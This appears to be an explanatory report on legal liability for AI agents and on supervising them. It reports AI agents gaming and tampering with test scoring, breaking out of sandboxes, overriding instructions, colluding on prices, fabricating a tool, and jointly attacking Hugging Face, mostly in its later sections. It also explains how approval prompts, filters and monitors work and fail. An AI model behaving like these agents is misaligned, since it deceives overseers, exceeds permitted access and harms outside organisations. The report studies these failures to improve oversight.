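If the law treats an agent as a tool, a victim may have to prove that the deployer was careless. An employer is normally liable for wrongs that employees commit at work, even if the employer was careful, but this rule doesn't cover tools because a tool can't commit a wrong. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents like human ones, so that a company is responsible for what its agent does in its name. This would help victims, who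 can rarely find out how carefully a company set up its agent.

### Contract, negligence and product liability

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led legal group, published a statement on harm caused by AI. It concluded that existing English law, including contract, negligence and product liability, can mostly deal with such harm, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). Mills & Reeve's *UKJT issues final legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) describes the statement as influential but not binding.

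A contract claim is the simplest route to compensation when the victim has a contract. PocketOS had contracts with its suppliers, and the rental firms had contracts with PocketOS, so each could check whether the company it had paid had breached its contract. But such contracts often cap compensation, and Shambaugh had no contract with anyone involved.

Contracts also determine who pays for an agent's orders. Nearly every US state has a law that lets software form a contract even if no person knew about it. Legislators wrote these laws for automated ordering systems, but the laws would probably require an American café to pay for 120 eggs its agent ordered by mistake. A customer who got free goods by showing an agent forged board minutes would have a much weaker claim, because fraud can undo a contract.

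A victim can sue for negligence without a contract, but has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the harm. The deployer is the most likely defendant because it chose the agent's permissions. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that the taskforce thinks developers of general-purpose models won't usually be liable for harm they couldn't foresee. But each published accident makes the next one easier to foresee. After PocketOS, a company that sells an agent able to delete production data without confirmation will struggle to argue that it couldn't foresee such a deletion. The taskforce also thinks that professionals may be negligent for not using AI when a competent colleague would have, so avoiding agents altogether isn't always safe.

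Product liability falls on manufacturers. New EU rules, due to take effect on 9 December 2026, treat software and AI as products. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The rules protect individuals and exclude data used for professional purposes, so a European company in PocketOS's position couldn't use them to claim compensation for its database.

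Software suppliers can sometimes be liable for how customers use their products. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a California court let job applicants pursue discrimination claims against Workday, which provides AI screening tools, on the theory that it had acted as an agent of the employers. Here "agent" has its older legal meaning, someone who acts on another's behalf. The court didn't decide whether Workday had discriminated.

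All these routes require a defendant the victim can find. Shambaugh might have had a claim for defamation, but the agent's operator never gave their own name. The operator had also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did.

### Can a company have no human director?

British law requires an ordinary company to have at least one human director, and Delaware, where many US companies are registered, requires all of its directors to be human. A board may let an agent set prices, hire staff and order stock, as Andon Labs does, but the directors remain responsible for supervising the business.

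US limited liability companies have more freedom, because their owners can decide by agreement how most of the management works. Some legal scholars argue that the owners could bind such a company to follow a program's decisions and then leave, so that software controlled it. A court might well reject this arrangement, and the company would still need people to deal with banks and tax authorities. If the arrangement worked, the company could own property and be sued, but there might be nobody for a court to punish.

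### If a shop's agent fixes prices

Suppose an agent manages a shop whose owner told it to make as much profit as possible. It emails the shop across the street, and the two agree to sell water for $2.50 a bottle when competition would have kept the price at $1.50. Nobody reads the emails for a year. In Andon Labs' simulations, agents repeatedly agreed on prices with competitors in this way.

The emails would be good evidence of an illegal agreement, and reasonable prices are no defence under US law. It is harder to determine whether the shop is responsible for the agreement. Its lawyers would argue that a conspiracy requires people who knowingly commit to a common plan, and that no person at the shop did. A court would probably reject this, because any business could otherwise escape the law by leaving its pricing to software. If an agent's emails can bind a company to buy eggs, they should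 probably also be able to commit it to a price.

Past cases only partly show who is responsible when an agent does harm. In 2015 David Topkins, an executive at an online poster seller, pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing prices with competitors and using software to carry out the deal, but humans had made the deal. A 2016 case in the EU's top court is a closer parallel. An outside contractor had shared one bidder's prices with its rivals, and the court ruled that a company is liable for such a contractor's actions if the company directed the contractor, knew of the scheme, or could have foreseen it and accepted the risk. An owner who sets an agent's goals and can read its emails would probably meet at least one of those conditions.

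| Possible defendant | What a claimant or prosecutor would have to prove |
|---|---|
| The shop's company | The shops agreed on prices, and the agent's emails count as the company's acts |
| The competitor | The same, which is easier if a human manager answered the emails |
| The owner or a director, personally | This person ordered the deal, or knew of it and took part by letting it continue |
| The supplier of the agent | It took part, for example by running both shops' agents and passing prices between them |
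| The model's developer | It knowingly joined or helped the scheme; a negligence claim would instead need a duty to the shop's customers, a foreseeable risk and a lack of reasonable care |

If each shop sold 1,000 bottles a month, their customers overpaid by $24,000 in a year. US courts triple the damages in such cases and can make either shop pay the full $72,000. The developer is the hardest defendant to hold liable. Published tests in which its model formed cartels could show that the risk was foreseeable, but not that the developer took part in this cartel. The same tests would make it harder for the owner to claim ignorance.

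### Official guidance

In January 2026 Singapore published a framework to guide businesses on agents. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as the first in the world to give comprehensive guidance on the subject. The framework says that companies, whether they build or buy their agents, should assess and limit the risks before deployment, make specific people accountable, use technical controls and help users to act responsibly. Of this advice, limiting an agent's access in advance would have helped PocketOS most.

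Singapore's framework for agentic AI is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do (Conventus Law, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*). A judge deciding whether a deployer took reasonable care may still consider what official advice was available, even if following it was voluntary.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked for public comments on securing agents in January 2026 and started an initiative on agent standards in February. Its standards are generally voluntary too. Australia is planning stricter oversight. After an OpenAI agent breached a health department website in June, the prime minister announced a regulator that will require rapid incident reports and impose penalties, according to an entry in the OECD's monitor. If those reports cover ordinary deployments, and companies also disclose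 how much work their agents do, Australia could begin to measure how often agents cause harm.

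## Can people supervise an agent that works for hours or days?

People can't check every action of an agent that works for hours, and when they try, they soon approve nearly everything. They can supervise it only if something else, such as permissions set in advance or an automatic filter, does most of the checking, so that they have only a few decisions to make and enough time for each.

### Approving every action

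With an approval prompt, the scaffold holds an action and shows it to a person, who can refuse it before anything happens. In principle, that makes approval prompts the strictest form of supervision.

If an agent takes 600 actions an hour and a person needs 10 seconds to judge each one, reviewing an hour of the agent's work takes 100 minutes, so one person can't keep up with one agent. If a filter sends the person only 2% of the actions, reviewing those 12 takes two minutes. The other 588 go ahead without human review, so safety depends on the filter picking out the harmful actions. The table extends the calculation to 1,000 agents and longer review times.

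| Actions reviewed per agent each hour | Time for each | Review per agent each hour | Reviewers for 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 600 | 10 seconds | 100 minutes | 1,667 |
| 12 (2%) | 10 seconds | 2 minutes | 33 |
| 12 (2%) | 2 minutes | 24 minutes | 400 |
| 12 (2%) | 10 minutes | 2 hours | 2,000 |

These reviewers never take a break. To keep 33 seats filled day and night, a company would need about 140 people working 40-hour weeks.

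Ten seconds is also too short for many decisions, because the prompt leaves out what the person needs to know. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a routine-looking command to run a setup script, which, if approved, lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. The same study examined 290 user reports and found that weak review by the user contributed to 105 of them. Of those, 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved an uninformative prompt, and some involved both.

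### How closely do people look?

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands in those prompts are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. They may find plans easier to judge than commands, and they see far fewer plans.

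Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who thought they were taking part in a general coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. At 600 actions an hour, an agent that asked about every action would reach 50 prompts in five minutes, while one that asked about 2% of them would take just over four hours.

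The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real owner, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval. Developers protecting their own data may well do better than 13.6%. The decline over a session is easier to believe because it matches *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), in which software practitioners reported clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

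Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't always check its actions as carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than the others, perhaps because heavy users both hear of more incidents and approve more actions. The participants were volunteers describing their own habits, so the true share could be higher.

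*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that referring more actions to a person can make an agent less safe if the person's attention runs out. Suppose an agent attempts ten dangerous actions in a day. If a filter refers the 20 actions it rates riskiest, including six of the dangerous ones, a fresh reviewer who refuses 80% of those six stops about five. If the filter refers 500 actions, including all ten dangerous ones, a tired reviewer who refuses only 20% of the ten stops two.

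### Letting a filter decide

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for Claude Code on several paid plans. This mode takes the user out of most decisions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers of actions. The agent may read and search files freely. It may also edit files inside the project, because the user can review and undo those changes. A second model allows or blocks other actions, such as running commands or fetching web pages.

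This second model reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent must stop and ask a person.

Anthropic tested the filter on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, and the filter missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses the engineers examined, the filter had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user's request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not clearly permit overwriting the project's shared history.

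The filter also wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions in a sample of 10,000. If that rate held for all 600 actions an hour, the agent would face 2.4 false blocks an hour and reach the limit of 20 after about eight hours. An agent meant to work for days would then stop and wait for a person about three times a day, even if it never attempted anything dangerous.

Suppose 1,000 agents take 600,000 actions in an hour and one in 10,000 is dangerous, so there are 60 dangerous actions. In the experiment with paid testers, the filter caught 89% of the dangerous commands. At that rate, it would catch about 53 of the 60 and miss seven. If it referred the 53 to people who refused as rarely as the testers did, they would stop about seven and approve 46. If the filter blocked them itself, it would stop all 53.

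A second check by people wouldn't catch many of the seven that the filter missed, either. Of the 116 dangerous commands that the filter allowed in the experiment, the testers refused only six. This is evidence against hurried approval, but not against expert review. Anthropic warns that the filter doesn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

Data from real use suggests the same. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

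### Limiting permissions in advance

A deployer can decide before a run which files, accounts and tools the agent may use. Software then blocks anything outside those limits without anyone having to watch, and this works as well for 1,000 agents as for one.

But people loosen the limits. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, according to Anthropic. Many of these rules allowed any command that starts a Python or JavaScript program, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

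Permissions also control which folders an agent can change, but they can't easily specify which changes its user wants. Several participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* had seen agents do more than they were asked while staying inside the permitted workspace.

Agents that hit a limit may look for a way around it, because developers design them to try alternatives. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt.

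### Reading the log and checking the result

A log can show everything an agent did, but only afterwards. At 600 actions an hour, one day's log contains 14,400 entries, and reading them at 10 seconds each takes 40 hours. If only one action was harmful, someone who reads a random 2% of the entries has a 2% chance of finding it. Logs are more useful for finding the cause once people know that something went wrong. Without an alarm, people may not check the log, and TechTarget reports that one of the 2026 break-ins by Claude models went unnoticed for months.

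Supervisors often skip the log and check the finished work instead, but checking the work is also hard. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people write short Python functions with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden defect that the supplied tests didn't catch. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions, yet they fixed only 28 of the 71 defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five.

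Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although those groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

A visible failure made people more alert, but only briefly. In tasks immediately after a failure, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects. When one correct result came between the failure and the task, they fixed only one of 11. The samples are small, but this drop in alertness may be a problem for anyone supervising a good agent, because its rare mistakes nearly always follow a run of correct work.

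Even so, a record of actions is better evidence than the agent's own account. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) describes a shop agent running GPT-5 that claimed to have a tool for filling an Amazon shopping cart. When a staff member doubted this, the agent gave the tool's name and settings. The tool didn't exist, which anyone could confirm by checking the scaffold's list of tools. An agent's written reasoning also deserves more caution than the record of its actions, since the reasoning may not reflect what led to them.

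### Automated monitoring

A monitor is a program, usually another model, that reads the log while the agent works. The supervisor sees only its alerts. Andon Labs turned to monitors when the agents running its seven vending machines produced more than it could read. To save money, it gave the monitors short, overlapping stretches of the log, which were often not enough to check whether an agent's statement was true. A second model later read much longer stretches to look for misconduct that built up over time.

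In 2026, OpenAI introduced a larger system to monitor its strongest models while they are trained and tested with tools. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough investigators. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes of a concerning finding. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. An agent taking 600 actions an hour could take several hundred more in that time, and the coding agent at PocketOS deleted the company's database in nine seconds.

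OpenAI's safety monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the models it watches, so monitoring 1,000 agents would use about as much as running 200 more. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI didn't disclose how much of its total computing the system covers.

A monitor can reduce a huge log to something people can read. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents examined tens of millions of runs in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, IT Brief reports. That is about seven a day, many of them from staff deliberately testing the system. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported themselves, and others they hadn't, but this doesn't show how many cases both missed. The monitor checked actions after the agent had taken them, so it could limit damage but not prevent the first mistake.

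### Spending limits

The software enforces a spending limit, as it does other permissions. It shows the supervisor a running total and blocks further purchases once the agent reaches the limit. The limit has to cover total spending as well as single purchases, or an agent can get around it by splitting one large order into many small ones. A limit on computing costs also stops an agent that is stuck in a loop, which would have saved some AutoGPT users money.

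A spending limit only counts money going out, so it doesn't prevent harmful actions that involve no spending, such as deleting a database or selling something for far too little. Andon Labs reports that in 2025 a customer persuaded one of its vending agents, running Claude Sonnet 4, to sell $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. The agent treated the sale as an injection of capital. A spending limit would not have stopped it, because the agent bought nothing, but a rule against selling credit below its face value would have.

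### Stopping a run

A stop button helps only if someone notices the problem in time. Watching an agent live can work for short tasks. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents on websites with manipulative designs, such as hidden terms. Participants were less likely to fall for these designs in 14 of 16 tasks when they supervised an agent, often because they ended the task when the agent did something unexpected. But eight of them described switching between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and they often missed actions because the screen changed quickly.

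There is little field evidence about longer runs. Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code found that experienced users interrupt more often, but this mostly concerns brief work. The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, and only one in 1,000 lasted longer than about 45 minutes. On Anthropic's platform where customers build their own agents, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex.

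Agents also stop on their own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did this more than twice as often as people interrupted it. Anthropic had Claude classify samples of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions to find out why each kind of stop happened.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply technical details or correct a mistake | 32% |
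| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To ask what an unclear request meant | 13% | They could carry on without more help | 7% |
| To ask for a login or other access it lacked | 12% | To do the next part, such as testing, on their own | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

When Claude paused, it mostly asked how to do the work, and only about one pause in nine was to get approval. An agent pauses like this only if it recognises that it is unsure. The PocketOS agent, by its own account, guessed that its deletion would affect only a test system and went ahead.

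Stopping an agent mid-task can also do damage. If an agent moving a database has deleted the old copy but not finished writing the new one, interrupting it can leave no complete copy. Stopping safely requires a backup or a way to undo the finished steps.

### What developers disclose

Customers can rarely tell how well a product handles any of this. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents from public information available up to 31 December 2025. The developers of 25 agents had published no results from internal safety tests, and 23 agents had no public information about testing by outsiders. Only four had a safety report on the agent itself rather than the underlying model.

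The developers of 20 of the 30 agents described a way to pause or stop them. Four agents that could run on their own had no documented way to stop them: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n's agents. Some business platforms let customers stop all their agents at once but not individual ones. Ten of the agents showed detailed records of their actions and reasoning. Twelve had no usage monitoring or told users only when they reached their usage limit.

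Developers may have safeguards they haven't documented publicly. Staufer and colleagues didn't test the products. They invited every developer to correct the entries, but only four sent substantive comments. The index is also almost a year old, and some developers will have published more since. But a business choosing an agent has the same public documents to rely on, which for most of these products don't show whether anyone tested the agent's safety.

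### Should anyone build a fully autonomous agent?

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* against building fully autonomous agents, meaning those that can write and run new code "beyond predefined constraints". This is the highest of the five levels of control they say a model can have. At the lowest, the model's output has no effect on what a program does next. In their view, each step up gives the model's errors more ways to spread and people fewer ways to intervene, and an agent at the top level could override human control altogether. They prefer semi-autonomous agents, which keep many of the benefits while a person retains some control.

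The definition covers less than the title suggests. Coding agents already write and run their own code, but the definition excludes one in a locked sandbox because it still has constraints. The agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem worked for 11 days with little human direction, and banning such work would have prevented very little harm. An agent that can only send emails could do more damage, even if it never writes any code.

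The other position is that supervision should depend on what an action could do and whether anyone can undo it. Anthropic holds a version of this view and opposes rules requiring a person to approve every action, arguing that they would slow the work without necessarily making it safer. It wants regulators to ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this position, but the evidence on approval fatigue supports it. Many developers want something similar. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for firm limits on agents, visible actions or a way to undo those actions.

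Supervision takes much less time if people review only the actions that can't be undone. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions on its platform were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An agent that takes 600 actions an hour would take about five of these. A person could review each one for two minutes, or 10 minutes an hour in total, but 1,000 agents would still need 160 reviewers. Andon Labs' staff caught a mistake this way when they reviewed an outgoing email in which a vending agent asked MIT about licensing algorithms for a customer's made-up project.

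This approach depends on identifying the dangerous actions in advance. Claude produced the 0.8% estimate by judging each action from limited context, and it could be wrong about the ones that matter most. A series of harmless-looking actions can also add up to serious harm. Mitchell's preferred alternative, a semi-autonomous agent, also has a weakness, because its safety depends on the person who retains control. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) acknowledge this in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, where they argue that long use of agents erodes the attention and skill that supervisors need. They recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and having them keep practising the work.

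The case against full autonomy is strongest for agents that can take irreversible actions with no outside check, and supervision based on stakes would also rule out those agents. For other agents, companies can often make an action reversible instead of assigning someone to approve it. Railway did this after the PocketOS accident by adding a 48-hour delay to deletions made by programs.

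## Can agents be kept inside their test environments?

An agent that can't affect anything outside its own computer needs much less supervision, because its mistakes are nearly always reversible. Developers therefore train and test agents in sandboxes. In 2026, agents repeatedly acted outside the limits of their tests. In the worst incident, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on another company, and OpenAI needed nine days to realise that its agents were responsible.

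### What a sandbox should guarantee

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers that carry out the actions a model requests. If an agent deletes every file in its sandbox, the developer discards that sandbox and starts another. Nothing the agent does should change other systems or expose data it wasn't given. In most of its tests, OpenAI also wanted to keep the agents apart so that each worked on its own task.

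An agent in a completely sealed computer can't do much useful work. Programmers rely on packages, ready-made software that they usually download, and many research tasks need the web. OpenAI let its agents install packages through a service it ran itself, but any such connection could also give an agent a way out of the test environment.

Isolation can also accidentally make a task impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 8 May 2026 an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using documents stored online, but its sandbox prevented it from opening them. The agent worked on the task for a long time and tried unsuccessfully to get internet access.

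A barrier that would stop one agent may not stop thousands. If each of 20,000 agents has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9999^20,000, or about 86%. If that agent can tell the others how it got out, they can all follow. A second barrier with the same failure rate would cut the chance of any escape to about 0.02%, but only if the two barriers fail independently. If both depend on the same software, a single flaw may defeat both.

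### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. To measure the models' full hacking ability, OpenAI switched off some of the safeguards it uses for customers. A research model was behind most of what followed. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never planned to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part, with reduced safeguards.

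The test involved tens of thousands of agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through a message board they improvised, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 went on to join the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They took login credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from access to one server to administrator access across several groups of servers. They also entered systems belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and used an account at another, unnamed service, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face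 breach* (2026). The breach did not affect data belonging to OpenAI's customers.

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem earlier.

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training left a note asking other agents for a missing file | No recorded response |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet from supposedly offline tasks | One team noticed a message board and forbidden internet access around this time |
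| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about a run of ExploitGym | Staff traced it to agents using a message board, but advised that the run didn't need to stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity crashed the package service | Staff rebuilt the service and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents got back onto the internet and set up a new message board | No recorded response |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a breach | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
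| 19–20 July | A security tool raised an alert about OpenAI's own systems | Staff stopped the tests and connected them to the breach |
| 21 July | | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible |

Sixty-nine days passed between the first note and the discovery that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Part of the delay came from poor communication inside the company. The leaders who handled the crash in July didn't know about the message board or understand how much it mattered. They fixed the security flaws they had found, which happened to erase the board, and restarted the tests with the same model.

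OpenAI found out about the attack on Hugging Face only after it was over. The alert on 19 July went off because the agents had also been breaking into OpenAI's own research systems. If they hadn't, OpenAI might have taken even longer to discover the attack.

### The monitors that weren't running

OpenAI already had automated monitors that read its models' written reasoning. They covered many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

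That estimate probably overstates what the monitors could have done in July, because OpenAI has since improved them using lessons from the incident. Alerts also help only if staff act on them. On 27 June staff received an alert and correctly traced it to agents using a message board, but let the test continue.

The agents also tried to alter the records of their own work, mainly to fool the program that would score them. METR found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors read. METR and OpenAI may be referring to different records. Either way, the agents' attempts at tampering are a reason to keep logs where agents can't edit them.

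### Four causes

OpenAI identified four kinds of misaligned behaviour that contributed to the attack. The first was reward hacking, or cheating to get a high score. In an old example, an AI playing a boat-racing game learned to hit the same targets repeatedly and never finished the race.

During training, OpenAI told one agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent got hold of the original, copied it and received a high score, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI later found that this kind of cheating had become more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. Developers can't simply punish every shortcut, because they often want clever ones.

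In the July test, most of the agents already had the correct answer by cheating. They kept going because they believed the scoring program would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so attacking a real company didn't improve their scores. OpenAI and METR both describe the attack as an attempt to get a better test score, but OpenAI emphasises the agents' search for solutions, while METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked.

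#### Tasks with no acceptable way to give up

The agents were also very persistent. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of these may have no solution. The 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that had been solved.

A simple scoring rule can make cheating an agent's best option. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0. On an impossible task, an agent scores 0 whether it works honestly or admits defeat. If cheating succeeds one time in 20, it scores 0.05 on average.

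Agents could be rewarded for stopping, but whoever scores them would need to know which tasks are really impossible, and nobody knows that for all 198. If the rule gives 0.2 points only for reporting an impossible task, an agent scores better by reporting it than by cheating. But if the rule gives 0.2 points for giving up on any task, an agent with a 10% chance of solving a difficult one will do better to quit. OpenAI is now expanding its use of graders that reward models for recognising broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

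ExploitGym scores aren't used to train the model, so the agents most likely picked up their habits in earlier training, which also included some impossible tasks that OpenAI had set by accident. Reasoning time probably mattered too. Agents were more likely to join the message board when OpenAI let them reason for longer, and some had far more reasoning time than any customer's agent gets.

A persistent agent can get past its sandbox even on an ordinary research task. OpenAI describes a model that was trying to improve the training of a small language model. It was told to post its results only on Slack, but the benchmark's rules said to post them on GitHub, a public site. The model spent an hour finding a way past its sandbox and posted them on GitHub. The harm was trivial, but the model had overridden a direct instruction to finish the job as the benchmark described it.

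#### What the agents learned from one another

OpenAI trains some of its models to divide up work using an official collaboration tool, and it believes this training also taught them to look for collaborators when they didn't have the tool. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, increased sharply.

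METR concluded that by working together, the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and some risked their own chance of passing to run experiments whose results would help the group. The team that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem similarly benefited from sharing work, but its members had permission and a common task.

The agents also adopted goals from one another. One stopped before running code on Hugging Face's systems because it recognised that this would be unauthorised. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission. The mistake resembles prompt injection, except that no outside attacker planted the message.

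Some agents left after calling the attack unethical, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. About 500 of the 1,200 agents on the message board never joined the attack, though some of them may have finished their runs before it started. Agents running the same model can evidently make different choices in similar situations, so a test of a few agents may not show what a thousand will do.

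### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident a few weeks later. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems during a hacking test, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters. The agents could reach real people without breaking out of the test environment, so AISI depended more heavily on the models behaving well.

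Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports 19 instances of unauthorised action by two models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The worst of these was an attack on a piece of open-source software. An agent submitted harmful code to it and made up online identities to press the maintainer into accepting the change. AISI had made the incident public by 6 August. It knows of no real-world harm.

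Here too, the tasks had no apparent solution, because AISI had set them up incorrectly. Cyber Daily reports that AISI thinks this pushed the models towards more extreme methods. AISI also hadn't realised that models with alignment training needed explicit instructions not to deceive people. Anthropic had trained one of the two models in this incident, which makes it harder to blame the July attack on something peculiar to OpenAI's research model.

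On 23 October AISI published a study that replayed the scenario with Mythos 5. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test didn't reduce the rate of attacks. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful, so a failure to recognise the harm doesn't fully explain its behaviour. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so the improvement may partly reflect their awareness of the test.

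### The wiki incident

OpenAI's agents had used an outside website as a message board before the attack on Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki* that they spent about two months exchanging tips on cheating in OpenAI's tests on DseWiki, a mostly inactive site. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* that they were doing ordinary web search tasks at the time, not hacking exercises.

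OpenAI confirmed the incident only after journalists had reported it. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) dates the company's statement to 5 September. Unnamed employees had told Reuters that they had known about the incident for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. It argued that the case resembled ones it had already disclosed and that the industry had no standard for reporting such cases.

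The first part of that defence is weak. Two members of Congress had asked OpenAI after the July attack whether it knew of similar incidents, and one of them says the company refused to answer. Mowshowitz points out that the wiki also showed that agents could start behaving this way during a harmless task, which the Hugging Face case couldn't show.

OpenAI has a better case when it argues that there is no clear reporting standard. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far wouldn't cover these events. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, and the European Commission has received a report about the wiki but won't say when it arrived. But the EU code OpenAI signed sets no deadline for reporting this kind of event, as Constantin (2026) notes in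 *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

More cases emerged after people started looking, and nobody knows how many remain undiscovered. On 5 October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, announced that agents it believes were OpenAI's had made unapproved edits to its wikis and had tried and failed to exploit a note-taking tool. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) reports that the agents' traffic may also have contributed to a partial outage in May. The foundation found no sign that anyone had compromised its systems or data. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed tests in which their agents reached real organisations.

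### Pauses and new rules

Immediately after the July attack, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research systems. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. OpenAI says the work to meet its new security standards was expensive and delayed its research.

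A research model gained limited internet access in September despite the first repairs, and OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. On 23 October it announced that it had resumed training with tighter security and no live internet access, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

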